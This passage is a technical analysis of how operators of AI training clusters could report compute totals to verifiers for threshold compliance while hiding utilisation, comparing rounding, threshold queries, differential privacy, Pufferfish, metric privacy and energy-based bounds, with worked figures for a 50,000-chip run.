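Rescaling also leaves ratios intact. In *CPU usage normalization and analysis*, a post on Google's forum for the data, Morichetta (2021) asked how to compare a task's processor use with the amount it had requested. Google engineer Nan Deng replied that dividing the first by the second would work, because the company had scaled both by the same number. Utilisation is such a ratio, so an operator that scaled its operations and its peak capacity by one secret factor would reveal its utilisation, which it wants to keep private, and hide the size of the run, which the verifier needs.

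Microsoft's logs from its Azure cloud show the same pattern. The 2017 version listed the number of processor cores in each virtual machine. The 2019 version, *AzurePublicDatasetV2*, which covers 2.7 million virtual machines over 30 days, gives only a bucket for the number of cores and another for memory. Both versions include every machine's processor utilisation at five-minute intervals. This suits researchers who study how to pack work onto servers, but a verifier of training scale would need exact hardware counts rather than detailed utilisation.

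Google protected the secrets that were hardest to hide by leaving out data. It published data from one cluster, an older one with ordinary hardware where no especially sensitive service dominated. An AI operator can't use this method, because the chips it left out might have done the rest of the training.

### Counting every chip-hour at full speed

A verifier can avoid learning the utilisation by assuming that every chip ran at its peak the whole time. For the example cluster, this gives the earlier upper limit of 2.85 × 10²⁶ operations. The operator reveals only how many chips it used and for how long, so the figure would be the same at 20% utilisation as at 60%. It overstates the actual number of operations by a factor of 1 ÷ utilisation, or about 2.9 here.

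Whether that matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the upper bound alone would show that the example run stayed below it. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the bound stops helping after day 23, and the operator would then have to accept being treated as if it had crossed the threshold or reveal something about its utilisation. Operators with poor utilisation suffer most, because the bound overstates their totals more than an efficient operator's. The two sides could narrow the gap by agreeing on a realistic maximum utilisation, say 50%, which would lower the bound to 1.43 × 10²⁶. The verifier would then have to trust that no operator exceeds that maximum.

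The peak also depends on how many bits each number has. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so an 8-bit run could exceed a bound that assumes 16 bits. Weighting each operation by the bit length of its numbers, as the American export rule does for computing capacity, prevents this.

### Yes-or-no answers

A yes-or-no answer is the coarsest form of binning. The operator, or trusted hardware in the data centre, tells the verifier only whether the total exceeds a threshold. With one answer for California's threshold and one for the European Union's, the verifier would know only that the example cluster's utilisation was between 3.5% and 35.1%.

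More thresholds narrow the range quickly. A recipient who chooses each new threshold in the middle of the remaining range halves it with every answer:

| Question | Threshold (operations) | Answer | Utilisation must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 × 10²⁶ | Below | 0% and 50% |
| 2 | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | Above | 25% and 50% |
| 3 | 1.07 × 10²⁶ | Below | 25% and 37.5% |
| 4 | 8.9 × 10²⁵ | Above | 31.3% and 37.5% |
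| 5 | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | 34.4% and 37.5% |
| 6 | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Below | 34.4% and 35.9% |
| 7 | 1.00 × 10²⁶ | Below | 34.4% and 35.2% |

After ten questions the range is a tenth of a percentage point wide. Schwarz and colleagues used a related trick on rounded clocks, adding a delay after the timed operation and lengthening it until a slow operation crossed one more tick than a fast one. With a clock rounded to 10 microseconds, they correctly classified more than 80% of operations that differed by 0.9 microseconds.

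What the recipient already knows matters as much as the number of answers. Kohlbrenner and Shacham describe an attacker who wants to know which of 10,000 websites someone has visited, and can ask whether the person has visited any site in a group. If the attacker learns that the person has visited at least one of the 10,000 but none of the first 5,000, two answers have revealed the status of 5,000 sites. Similarly, a rival who already believes that a competent operator's utilisation is between 30% and 40% needs only four yes-or-no answers to narrow it to a range about 0.6 percentage points wide.

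A verifier can learn just as much by asking about one threshold repeatedly. If it asks every day whether the run has passed 10²⁵ operations, the answer changes between the sixth and the seventh day, which places utilisation between 33.1% and 38.6%. A legal duty to report as soon as a run crosses a threshold would have the same effect. The EU's AI Act allows developers up to two weeks to notify the European Commission, which blurs the date. If a notice arrives on day 15, the run could have crossed the threshold on any day from the first to the fifteenth, so utilisation could be anything above 15.4%.

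An operator that wants to rely on yes-or-no answers would therefore have to agree in advance on a short list of thresholds and on one date for the answers. It would also have to count the answers it gives to all parties together, because a regulator, a cloud provider and a foreign government that each ask two or three questions could work out the utilisation by sharing their answers.

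## How much noise can be added before the size of a training run is lost?

The more rounded answers an operator gives, the more they leak, and rounding has no ε to measure the total. With Laplace noise, each report has an ε, and these add up across reports, so an operator can cap what all recipients together learn. The noise makes the reported figures less accurate, by an amount that depends mainly on the unit of protection.

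For a training cluster, the unit could be one chip-hour, one hour of the whole cluster, or the entire run. The calculations below set ε to 1 in each case and use busy time, counted in chip-hours. A chip that is busy for a full hour reports 1, and one that is idle for 15 minutes of it reports 0.75. No chip can be busy for more than an hour in an hour, so the operator doesn't have to choose a ceiling. The example cluster's chips are busy almost all the time, so the true total is about 79.2 million chip-hours.

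Independent errors partly cancel in a sum, so Laplace noise gives

typical error of a sum of k noisy figures = 1.41 × (sensitivity ÷ ε) × √k.

| Unit of protection | Sensitivity (chip-hours) | Noisy figures in the total | Typical error (chip-hours) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip-hour | 1 | 79.2 million | 12,600 | 0.02% |
| One hour of the cluster, reported hourly | 50,000 | 1,584 | 2.8 million | 3.6% |
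| One hour of the cluster, one total at the end | 50,000 | 1 | 70,700 | 0.1% |
| The whole run | 79.2 million | 1 | 112 million | 141% |

### Fifty thousand copies of one answer

When the unit is one chip-hour, each chip can add its own noise before it reports, as a Windows PC does. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 hours, which is longer than the hour being reported, so a fully busy chip might report 2.3 hours or minus 0.4. A verifier can learn almost nothing about a chip from a single report, but the sum of all 79.2 million reports is still within about 0.02% of the truth, which is accurate enough for any verifier.

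The cancellation that rescues the total also exposes the cluster. All 50,000 chips run the same program and stop together, so a recipient can treat their reports for one hour as 50,000 measurements of the same quantity. The noise left in the average is

1.41 ÷ √50,000 ≈ 0.006 hours,

or 0.6 percentage points of busy time. A 20-minute restart lowers that hour's figure by 33 points and a two-minute checkpoint lowers it by 3.3, so both are visible in a single round of reports.

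A smaller ε only means the recipient needs more data. At ε = 0.1, the noise in each hourly average grows to about 6 points, which hides a single checkpoint. But if the operator saves the model every three hours, the recipient can compare the 528 hours that contain a checkpoint with the 1,056 that don't. The noise in that comparison is about 0.3 points, a tenth of the checkpoints' effect.

Second-by-second power readings would leak more. With a ceiling of 750 watts and ε = 1, each reading carries noise with a standard deviation of about 1,060 watts, which hides a single chip's 290-watt dips. Averaging over the cluster reduces the noise to 4.7 watts, so the four-second rhythm would be visible within a few seconds. An observer could then use it to infer something about the model's parameters and tokens per step.

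The guarantee still holds, but it covers a change to only one chip-hour. A pause of the whole cluster changes 50,000 chip-hours, which loosens the limit on the ratio of probabilities from e to e^50,000. Operating-system telemetry doesn't have this problem because the owners of a million PCs don't all close the same app at the same moment.

Even a single chip loses its protection over time. A chip that reports every hour for 66 days sends 1,584 reports, so its total ε is 1,584, and the largest ratio of probabilities in the worst case, e^1,584, has 688 digits. In practice, a recipient who averaged one chip's reports would learn its average busy time to within about 3.6 percentage points.

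The operator could instead fix each chip's total ε at 1 and divide it among the 1,584 reports. Each report would then need 1,584 times as much noise, and the cluster's total would be off by 20 million chip-hours, or 25%. A chip that keeps quiet until the end and reports one noisy total does much better:

| How a chip with a total ε of 1 reports | Noise on each report | Error in the cluster's total |
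|---|---|---|
| Every hour, 1,584 reports | 2,240 hours | 25% |
| Once, at the end | 2,240 hours | 0.6% |

The noise per report is the same in both rows because a chip's total can change by up to 1,584 hours. But the second row has only 50,000 noisy figures to add up, instead of 79.2 million.

Microsoft's stored answers would also stop ε from growing, at least for a chip whose busy time stays the same, but they would not hide the cluster's average. Under the error bound Ding and colleagues prove for the one-bit method, one round of reports from 50,000 chips reveals their average to within about 1.3% of the range at least 95% of the time, so a recipient has little need for a second round.

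### One hour of the whole cluster

To hide what the whole cluster did in a given hour, the noise has to mask a change of 50,000 chip-hours. Someone has to add up the chips' exact readings for that hour and then add one random number to the total. The random number has a standard deviation of 70,700 chip-hours, so an hour of full work might be reported as 120,000 chip-hours or as minus 20,000.

A rival then learns little from a single hourly report. If they start out thinking the cluster was equally likely to have been working or idle in that hour, the report can make them at most 73% sure either way. The noise also hides the regular checkpoints, because comparing the 528 checkpoint hours with the rest would now involve noise of 7.5 percentage points, more than twice the 3.3-point effect.

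Longer events get less protection. A six-hour idle period spans six units, which raises ε for that event to 6 and the largest ratio of probabilities to about 400. Weekly averages are off by about 11%, so a recipient would notice a week in which the cluster ran at half its normal rate. The verifier wants the run's total, which is accurate to within 3.6% when the recipient adds up the hourly reports, or within 0.1% when the operator adds noise only once, to the final sum.

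That makes one hour of the cluster the most useful of the three units. It hides the timing of restarts and stalls, which hourly averages expose, and still gives the verifier a good estimate of the total. It does not hide the operator's average over the whole run, because no single hour has much influence on that average.

### The whole run

If the noise must hide whether the run took place at all, the sensitivity is the most that any run on this cluster could have contributed in 66 days, which is 79.2 million chip-hours. The standard deviation of the noise is then 112 million chip-hours, more than the total, and the reported total would be negative in 18% of cases.

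The verifier could not even distinguish a cluster that trained for 66 days from an idle one with more than 73% confidence. Increasing ε makes the total more accurate, but only slowly. Reducing the typical error to 10% requires an ε of 14, at which the probability of a given report may differ between the two cases by a factor of 1.2 million. A guarantee that weak would give an operator almost no privacy.

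### Running totals and the tree method

A verifier that has to act during training needs a running total, updated perhaps every hour, and the operator would still want to protect each hour of the cluster's telemetry at ε = 1.

Adding fresh noise to every running total works poorly. The cluster's activity in the first hour affects all 1,584 totals, so each total gets only 1/1,584 of the privacy budget and its noise reaches 112 million chip-hours, as much as when protecting the whole run. Summing noisy hourly reports works better, but the error grows with every hour.

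In 2010, Dwork and colleagues and, independently, Chan, Shi and Song proposed a compromise between the two, now known as the binary tree mechanism. Applied to the cluster, it works like this:

1. The operator adds up its exact busy time in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 hours. Each block consists of two blocks of the next smaller size, which gives the structure its tree shape.
2. It adds noise to each block's total once, when the block is complete.
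3. To publish a running total, it adds up the fewest blocks that cover the hours so far. After seven hours these are hours 1–4, hours 5–6 and hour 7.

Every hour belongs to at most 11 blocks, so each block gets an ε of 1/11 and noise of about 778,000 chip-hours. Each running total is the sum of at most ten blocks, and the final one is the sum of four, because 1,584 = 1,024 + 512 + 32 + 16. *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* notes that the method also takes very little memory, since the number of stored partial sums grows only with the logarithm of the number of reports.

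For a 66-day run with hourly reports, the gain is small:

| Method | Noise | Typical error at the worst hour | Typical error in the final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of noisy hourly reports | Laplace | 2.8 million | 2.8 million (3.6%) |
| Tree | Laplace | 2.5 million | 1.6 million (2.0%) |
| Tree | Gaussian | 2.2 million | 1.4 million (1.8%) |

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, provides a slightly weaker guarantee. It allows the probability of any set of outputs to exceed the usual limit by a small amount δ, here one in a million. In return, when the allowance is divided among 11 blocks, Gaussian noise has to grow only by √11, or 3.3-fold, while Laplace noise has to grow 11-fold. This advantage is partly offset because Gaussian noise starts out three times as large, at about 4.2 times the sensitivity for ε = 1.

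The tree helps much more when reports are frequent. If the cluster reported every minute and the noise had to hide only a single minute of its activity, the sum of separate noisy reports would typically be off by 363,000 chip-hours by the end of the 95,040-minute run. With the tree, the error at the worst minute would be 80,000 chip-hours with Laplace noise and 58,000 with Gaussian noise.

*The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that no method can make the largest error in a series of n running totals grow more slowly with n than the binary tree mechanism does, even if the method sees all the data in advance. The tree keeps this error proportional to (log n)²/ε with Laplace noise and, for fixed ε and δ, to (log n)^1.5 with Gaussian noise. The previous best limit had left open an improvement by a factor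 of log n. Other researchers have designed trees with smaller constants, which could reduce the figures above somewhat.

### Intel's noisy energy counters

Intel has added random noise to a hardware counter since 2021, though on its ordinary processors and without stating an ε. The counter is part of RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), an interface that reports how much energy a processor has used and updates about every millisecond. In 2020, the PLATYPUS attack showed that software could infer secret data from these readings, including data inside Intel's protected SGX memory areas.

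Intel's first fix, released with its advisory *2020.2 IPU* (2020), made the energy counter return an estimate based on processor activity instead of the measured energy. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* gives the resulting error as 0 to 50% for readings one second apart. In 2021 Intel replaced the estimate with the measured value plus random noise and changed how often the counter updates. It described the new method as a better trade-off between security and accuracy.

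The newer filter typically changes the power calculated from readings a second apart by a standard deviation of less than 2%, compared with 5–15% for readings 100 milliseconds apart. Errors independent from reading to reading would shrink from 5–15% to 1.6–4.7% over a second, so Intel's figures are consistent with noise that mostly cancels out. By the same rule, an hourly average would be off by about 0.03%, though Intel's figures stop at one second. An operator would want noise on AI chips to behave this way, hiding detail from moment to moment while keeping the long-run total.

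One small test casts doubt on the accuracy of longer averages. Tarara, in *RAPL, SGX and energy filtering*, rented a two-processor server, left it idle and recorded its energy use for five minutes with the filter off and on. With the filter on, the readings were extremely noisy and their mean was higher. He had expected the mean to stay the same and concluded that the filtered signal was unusable. The test was short and covered only an idle machine, and he did not identify which version of the filter was running. Intel's own illustration also shows an upward shift. In it, a program that uses 169 or 171 joules, depending on its data, might show 165 to 185 joules once filtered, a range centred on 175.

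A bias of this sort would matter more to a verifier than a large random error. Laplace noise has a mean of zero by design, so any error it adds to a total is due to chance. But a filter that adds 3% on average will make the total 3% too high after a day and still 3% too high after 66 days.

Intel's noise has not reliably stopped attackers either. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (Le Gonidec, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks through power management, describes researchers who defeated the noise by making a processor repeat the same secret-dependent instructions thousands of times and measuring the power each time. Averaging repeated readings from one processor reduces noise in the same way as averaging across the 50,000 chips. If the filtered readings in Intel's illustration were spread evenly between 165 and 185 joules, a thousand of them would give the mean to within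 0.2 joules, and the two programs differ by 2 joules. The survey also reports that attackers have inferred secrets from as little as one reading every 10 milliseconds, so coarser readings alone are not a dependable alternative.

Exact energy readings are sometimes available through a channel the filter doesn't cover. *OOPS!*, by Mishra, Arya and colleagues, examined a server whose processor had the filter switched on and found that the server's management controller, a separate small computer for remote maintenance, could still obtain unfiltered readings. The researchers told Intel in June 2024, and Intel replied that attacks through this channel were out of scope for its current products. Intel had already had to extend the filter to another energy register because of a related flaw, which Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-23984* (2024) dates to September 2024.

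In an AI data centre, the energy the chips use can also be measured at the server's power supplies, the rack's power meters and the utility's connection to the site. Adding noise to the chips' own readings gives the promised protection only if the recipient cannot see any of these other measurements.

### From busy time and energy to operations

Legal thresholds are set in operations, which neither busy time nor energy measures directly. Busy time gives only the earlier ceiling of 2.85 × 10²⁶ operations, which assumes that every chip ran at peak speed. Noise of 3.6% moves this ceiling to between 2.75 and 2.95 × 10²⁶, which hardly matters when the actual number of operations is a third of the ceiling.

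Energy use follows computation more closely, because every operation uses some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on an NVIDIA A100, using matrix multiplications in five number formats and with different kinds of data. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of 25. Most of that variation came from the number format. Among 16-bit operations, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

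At an average of 620 watts per chip, the example cluster uses 1.77 × 10¹⁴ joules in 66 days, or about 49 gigawatt-hours. If the A100's range held for its chips, a verifier who knew this energy exactly could conclude the following:

| What the verifier knows besides the energy | Operations in the run | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the number format | 9 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3% to 79% |
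| The run used 16-bit arithmetic | 8.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 28% to 56% |

Even in the second row, the verifier cannot tell whether the run crossed 10²⁶. Random noise of a few percent on the energy would widen these ranges only slightly. Even without added noise, the operator's utilisation can be estimated only to within a factor of two, because energy use is only loosely related to the number of operations.

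Much of this uncertainty disappears if the operator is honest and the verifier can run a sample of the same work on the same type of chip. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the limits of the range agreed to within 2–3%. The remaining error would then be about as large as the error in the noisy hourly reports.

The energy readings contain errors even before noise is added. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which tested more than 70 GPUs, found that the built-in sensor samples power during only 25% of the runtime on the A100 and H100. Power draw during the other 75% can be very different. If the unsampled moments fall at random points of the training step, the errors cancel over a long run. If the sensor keeps sampling the same part of each step, the errors don't cancel, and the readings from every chip in the cluster may be wrong in the same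 direction. By comparing the sensor with an external meter, the researchers reduced the error in energy measurements by 35% on average. Kimpson and colleagues found no published accuracy for the A100's energy counter and assumed an error of 5% either way.

Their main question was how much computation an operator could leave out of its declaration without the energy total giving it away. A verifier can raise an alarm only if the total exceeds the most that the declared work could plausibly have used. The slack below that limit could, in principle, have paid for other work, which gives the bound

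undeclared operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation.

The undeclared work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free on the chips. Kimpson and colleagues express the undeclared work as a share of the operations the machine could perform at its peak, in the declared format, over the same period. In the worst case the share is 1.16. They also showed by experiment that a share of at least 0.41 is physically possible on one chip, so the true limit for an energy reading lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

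At the example cluster's utilisation of 35%, their formula gives a share of about 1.0. That is 2.85 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times the declared run. Further knowledge brings the worst case down step by step:

| What the verifier can establish | Largest undeclared share it cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy per operation, by re-running the declared work | 0.34 |
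| Also that any undeclared work resembles two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 |
| Also that the chips stayed warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the chips' clock speed, which also determines their voltage. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the work leaves the share at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking the clock from outside is ready for use. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what an evasive operator would do. All the figures come from A100s tested one at a time, with energy readings from the chips' own counters. The researchers could not vary the clock and have not extended the bound to a whole data centre.

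They set random measurement noise to zero in their bound because it averages out the longer the verifier watches, whereas the uncertainty about energy per operation stays the same however long the run lasts.

Noise would become the main source of error only if a trusted counter measured operations directly, and none of NVML's nine counters does. With such a counter, one hour of the whole cluster's activity could change the total by as much as 1.8 × 10²³ operations, the cluster's hourly peak. If noise were added once, to the final total, with ε = 1, the typical error would be 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or 0.26% of the example run. That run ended 0.21% below the 10²⁶ threshold, so its reported total would exceed the threshold about one time in six. The reported total for a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations would practically never exceed it.

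## Does differential privacy protect a company's secrets?

Differential privacy lets a collector learn facts about a whole population while hiding what each member contributed. An operator's secrets are facts about its whole population of chips, so noise that hides one chip-hour, or one hour of the whole cluster, does not protect them. The run's total stays accurate, and that total reveals the operator's utilisation.

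### Facts about a population

The inventors of differential privacy wanted researchers to learn the overall properties of a dataset without exposing individuals. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) explain in *Attribute Privacy* that it does not aim to protect information about a population. Suppose a differentially private study finds a link between smoking and lung disease. Anyone who knows that a participant smokes can now infer that they are at higher risk. The privacy guarantee still holds, because the study would have found the same link without that person.

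Utilisation is a fact of this kind. In the example cluster it is an average over 79.2 million chip-hours. Changing any one chip-hour moves the average by at most 1.3 millionths of a percentage point, and the noise only has to hide a change of that size.

Architecture is less obviously a fact about a population, since nobody calculates it by averaging, but every chip in the run works on the same model with the same step length. If the operator deleted one chip's records, the other 49,999 would still show the same rhythm. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a medical database. Removing the record of a person with an infectious disease does not protect that person if relatives' records show who caught it. Protection would require enough noise to make the database look like one with everyone's record removed, and that much noise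 would ruin the data.

The definition extends to groups of records, but Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantee is meaningful only when the group is small relative to the dataset. Raising the example cluster from 35% to 45% utilisation changes every chip-hour by a tenth of its range. If the noise gives each chip-hour an ε of 1, the probability of a given set of reports can differ between the two utilisation levels by a factor of up to e^7,900,000.

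The same problem arises outside AI. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mentions cloud providers that publish logs of their clusters but treat the mix of server types as a business secret. Adding noise to each record would not hide the mix, because it is a property of the whole log and the errors cancel across records.

An operator could still choose an ε so small that the total becomes uncertain. Suppose each chip reports its operations as a share of its hourly peak, with ε = 0.001. The noise in the sum is then about 45% of the true total, enough to hide the difference between 35% and 45% utilisation. But the operator would have to find that setting by trial and error, because the ε of a chip-hour is not directly related to what a rival can learn about the firm. It would be simpler to decide how well to hide the utilisation and calculate the noise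 from that.

### The firm as the unit of protection

If the secret belongs to the firm, the firm could be the unit of protection. This works when the data covers many firms. If an industry body publishes the average utilisation of n operators, one firm can move the average by at most 100/n percentage points, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 141/n points. That is 1.4 points with 100 firms and 14 with ten.

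A verifier asks about one firm, so n is 1 and there is no population to learn about. The noise then has to give each possible report almost the same probability whatever the firm did, even if it trained nothing. That is why, as shown earlier, the noise hid the total for a whole run.

Even among several firms, one may account for most of the total. Suppose nine operators each perform 10²⁵ operations in a year and the tenth performs 10²⁶. Laplace noise that hides the largest operator has a standard deviation of 1.4 × 10²⁶, about three-quarters of the industry's total of 1.9 × 10²⁶. If the collector instead caps every contribution at 10²⁵, the noise shrinks tenfold, but the reported total is 47% too low. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the same choice between more noise and a low total for US business statistics, where a single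 hospital or large shop can account for most of the jobs in a rural area.

Some statisticians have proposed weaker guarantees for larger firms. In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) consider this hard to justify as policy. They also question differential privacy's aim of hiding whether a business is in the data at all. Everyone knows that Disneyland exists, but it may want to hide its exact number of employees. A cluster of 50,000 chips is similarly hard to conceal, and its operator mainly wants to stop others from learning its precise utilisation. Several newer privacy definitions let the owner of the data state what to hide.

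### Pufferfish: naming the secret and the beliefs

Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, set out a general framework that lets experts in a field write privacy definitions for their own data. The data's owner specifies

- a set of secrets, such as "utilisation is 35%" and "utilisation is 45%";
- the pairs of secrets that a recipient should find hard to tell apart;
- a class of probability distributions, each standing for what an attacker might believe about how the data came about.

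A procedure satisfies the definition if, for every such pair s and s′, every belief θ in the class and every possible output,

P(output, given s and θ) ≤ e^ε × P(output, given s′ and θ).

An output can therefore change the odds between two paired secrets by a factor of at most e^ε. If a rival thinks 35% is twice as likely as 45% before a report at ε = 1, it can think 35% at most 5.4 times as likely afterwards. Ordinary differential privacy treats the data as fixed and only the noise as random. Pufferfish treats the data as random too, so it can account for correlated records, such as those of synchronised chips.

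Hiding one specified secret requires much less noise. The Wasserstein mechanism, from *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016), scales the noise to how far the answer's distribution shifts when one secret replaces the other. If the rival knows the chips and the dates, raising utilization from 35% to 45% adds 2.85 × 10²⁵ operations to the total. At ε = 1, Laplace noise of that scale has a standard deviation of 4.0 × 10²⁵, or 40% of the run's total. Hiding the difference between 0% and 100% would take ten times as much noise.

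The guarantee holds only if the real attacker's beliefs belong to the chosen class. An operator might assume, for example, that nobody outside knows how many chips it has, in which case outsiders could infer little about utilisation from an exact total. If a licence application or NVIDIA's inventory later revealed the number, the assumption would fail, and the operator could not withdraw the total it had already published.

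The 2016 paper tested its methods on physical activity records and on more than a million power consumption readings. The power test is the closest of these to chip telemetry. But Zhang and colleagues describe the paper's work as protecting individuals, and they note that Kifer and Machanavajjhala left the protection of secrets about whole datasets, including those of businesses, to future work.

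Pufferfish's guarantee can also fail when reports are repeated, as Bai and colleagues show with a contrived example. In a version adapted to utilisation, the operator always reports two figures, one below 40% and one above. One is true, and the operator draws the other at random from what the rival already considers plausible. If utilisation is 35%, the report might read "35% and 47%". The rival cannot tell which figure is real, so its belief about whether utilisation is above or below 40% does not change, and the leakage by Pufferfish's measure is zero. If the operator then repeats the procedure and reports "35% and 52%", the rival can tell that 35% is the true figure because it appears in both reports.

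Adding more secrets or more beliefs did not reliably fix this in their other examples. They prove that the privacy losses of several Pufferfish procedures can add up as ε does, and still do so after further processing, only if the procedures satisfy inequalities of the same form as differential privacy. They therefore start from a differentially private method and calculate how much protection its ε gives the named secrets. They tested this on sequences in which each value depends on the one before, and their answers were more accurate than those of earlier Pufferfish methods whose privacy losses add up.

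### Hiding a property of the whole dataset

Zhang and colleagues used Pufferfish to define attribute privacy, in which the owner of a table with one row per record and one column per attribute wants to release one quantity while hiding another. In dataset attribute privacy, the secret is a property of the table itself, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease. In distributional attribute privacy, the secret is a parameter of the process that generated the rows. Their example is a chemical experiment whose owner wants to hide whether the probability that a trial includes a compound is 0.2 or 0.8.

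For chip telemetry, the rows might be chip-hours and the columns power, memory and operations. The definition assumes that the rows are independent draws from one distribution, but 50,000 chips that start and stop together are not independent. For the first version, Zhang and colleagues give an efficient method that adds Gaussian noise, which works exactly if the attributes follow a joint bell curve. For the second, they add noise in proportion to how strongly the secret affects the released quantity. The paper does not claim a test on real data as a contribution.

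This approach is better at hiding a model's number of layers than the operator's utilisation. It is hard to infer the number of layers from a run's total, so an operator could release the total and hide the number of layers with little noise. Utilisation is the total divided by a publicly known number, so hiding utilisation means blurring the total by the same proportion.

Lin and colleagues chose a more direct measure, summary statistic privacy, which is the probability that the best possible attacker guesses the secret to within a stated tolerance after seeing the released data. Suppose a rival thinks any utilisation from 20% to 60% is equally likely, and the tolerance is two percentage points either way. Without a report, the rival's chance of guessing within the tolerance is 4 points out of 40, or 10%. If the operator reveals only which half of that range utilisation is in, the chance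 rises to 4 out of 20, or 20%.

Lin and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much any method must distort the data to keep an attacker's probability of guessing the secret low, and show that simple binning comes within a small constant factor of that limit in many cases. Rounding alone cannot satisfy differential privacy. However, their approach requires a stronger assumption than differential privacy does, because the guessing probability depends on what the attacker believed beforehand.

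They tested binning on two real datasets:

- The first held the average daily views of 117,277 Wikipedia pages. They wanted to release the figures but hide the mean over all pages, which shows the scale of the business. They moved the mean to the middle of its bin by adding the same number to every page's figure. The result matched the theoretical limit. Adding separate Gaussian or Laplace noise to each page distorted the data and left the mean nearly intact.
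- The second held network traffic from AT&T customers, and the secret was the level that only 5% of the values exceed. Binning again did better than the alternatives in general, although the data did not follow the distribution that the method assumes. A few runs of a differentially private method beat it through lucky random draws.

These tests used a simplified measure, in which the attacker just reads the secret off the released data. On AI chips, the method would also reveal the operator's training rhythm, because adding the same number to every power reading hides the average but preserves every dip. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects only one secret and that they cannot say how the protection weakens over several releases.

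A year later, three of the same researchers addressed both the repeated releases and the dependence on prior beliefs. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, divide the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret after the release by the best chance before it. They take the logarithm of this ratio, using the starting belief that makes it largest. A single yes-or-no answer can at most double the chance. Leakage adds up over releases, so ten answers can multiply the chance by as much as 1,024, consistent with repeated threshold questions halving the range each time.

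The measure is hard to compute in general, but Wang and colleagues give an efficient method for procedures without randomness. On a real tabular dataset, their binning lost less accuracy than methods designed for attribute privacy or for an older leakage measure. The analysis mostly covers secrets with finitely many possible values.

Very little of this work deals with data from computer clusters. *Privacy-Preserving Sharing of Data Analytics Runtime Metrics for Performance Modeling* (2024) is about organisations that pool records of how long their data-processing jobs take. An online retailer, for instance, would share synthetic records that preserve the relation between a job's size and its running time, so that recipients can learn how jobs behave in general without learning how many sales the retailer processed. No published work seems to have applied any of these definitions to the logs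 of AI chips.

### Privacy that depends on distance

Distance-based or metric differential privacy keeps the original definition but replaces the fixed ε with a distance between the two possible values:

P(output from x) ≤ e^d(x, x′) × P(output from x′).

Metric differential privacy keeps nearby values hard to tell apart, but distant ones may be easy to distinguish. Its best-known use, in *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012), protects a person's location. If each kilometre counts as one unit of distance, the probability of reporting a given location can differ by a factor of up to e between two addresses a kilometre apart, and up to about 22,000 between two towns ten kilometres apart. A weather app can find the right town without learning the street. Location Guard and several other privacy tools use the idea, according to *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications*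 (2018).

The definition needs no assumption about the attacker's beliefs, but someone has to choose the distance it uses. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) notes that the choice should depend on the application. For business data, the main candidates are the difference between logarithms, which protects every firm to the same percentage, and the difference between square roots, which protects small firms to a larger percentage than large ones.

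Webb and colleagues prefer to measure distance between the square roots of employee counts. A range of 10% either way hides nothing about an ice-cream shop with three employees, because it runs only from 2.7 to 3.3. For Disneyland Resort, which has about 36,000 employees, the range is 3,600 either way, even though the company already publishes the number to the nearest thousand. With square roots and a distance of 0.5, the shop's range becomes 1.5 to 5.0 employees and Disneyland's about 190 either way. Webb and colleagues tested their methods on confidential records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose current method suppresses about 60% of the 3.6 million figures in the published tables.

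Their reasons carry over poorly to training runs, so the logarithm seems the better fit. Nobody can estimate the size of a small run by looking at the data centre from outside, and a rival cares about the ratio between 35% and 45% utilisation whether the run is large or small. The square root would also give the largest runs the least protection in percentage terms, and those runs probably contain the most valuable secrets.

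The Australian Bureau of Statistics already uses this kind of noise, multiplying business figures by a random factor whose logarithm follows a Laplace distribution. It finds this easier to carry out than suppressing figures and says the method satisfies a version of Pufferfish privacy. The method also helps prevent someone from recovering one business's figure by subtracting overlapping regional totals.

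### One noisy total on a logarithmic scale

An operator could apply the same technique to the total of a training run:

1. It calculates the exact total, here 9.98 × 10²⁵ operations, and takes the natural logarithm, 59.865.
2. It draws one random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 0.25. Suppose that the draw is +0.18.
3. It adds the two and converts back, which gives a reported total of 1.19 × 10²⁶.

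The draw multiplies the total by a random factor, in this case 1.2. For two possible totals x and x′, the largest ratio between the probabilities of any report is

e^(|ln x − ln x′| ÷ 0.25) = (x ÷ x′)⁴, where x is the larger total.

When the chips and the dates are public, the ratio of two totals equals the ratio of the utilisations. For utilisations of 45% and 35%, that ratio is 1.286, and its fourth power is 2.73, or about e.

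| Two possible utilisations | Largest ratio between the probabilities | How sure a rival can become, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
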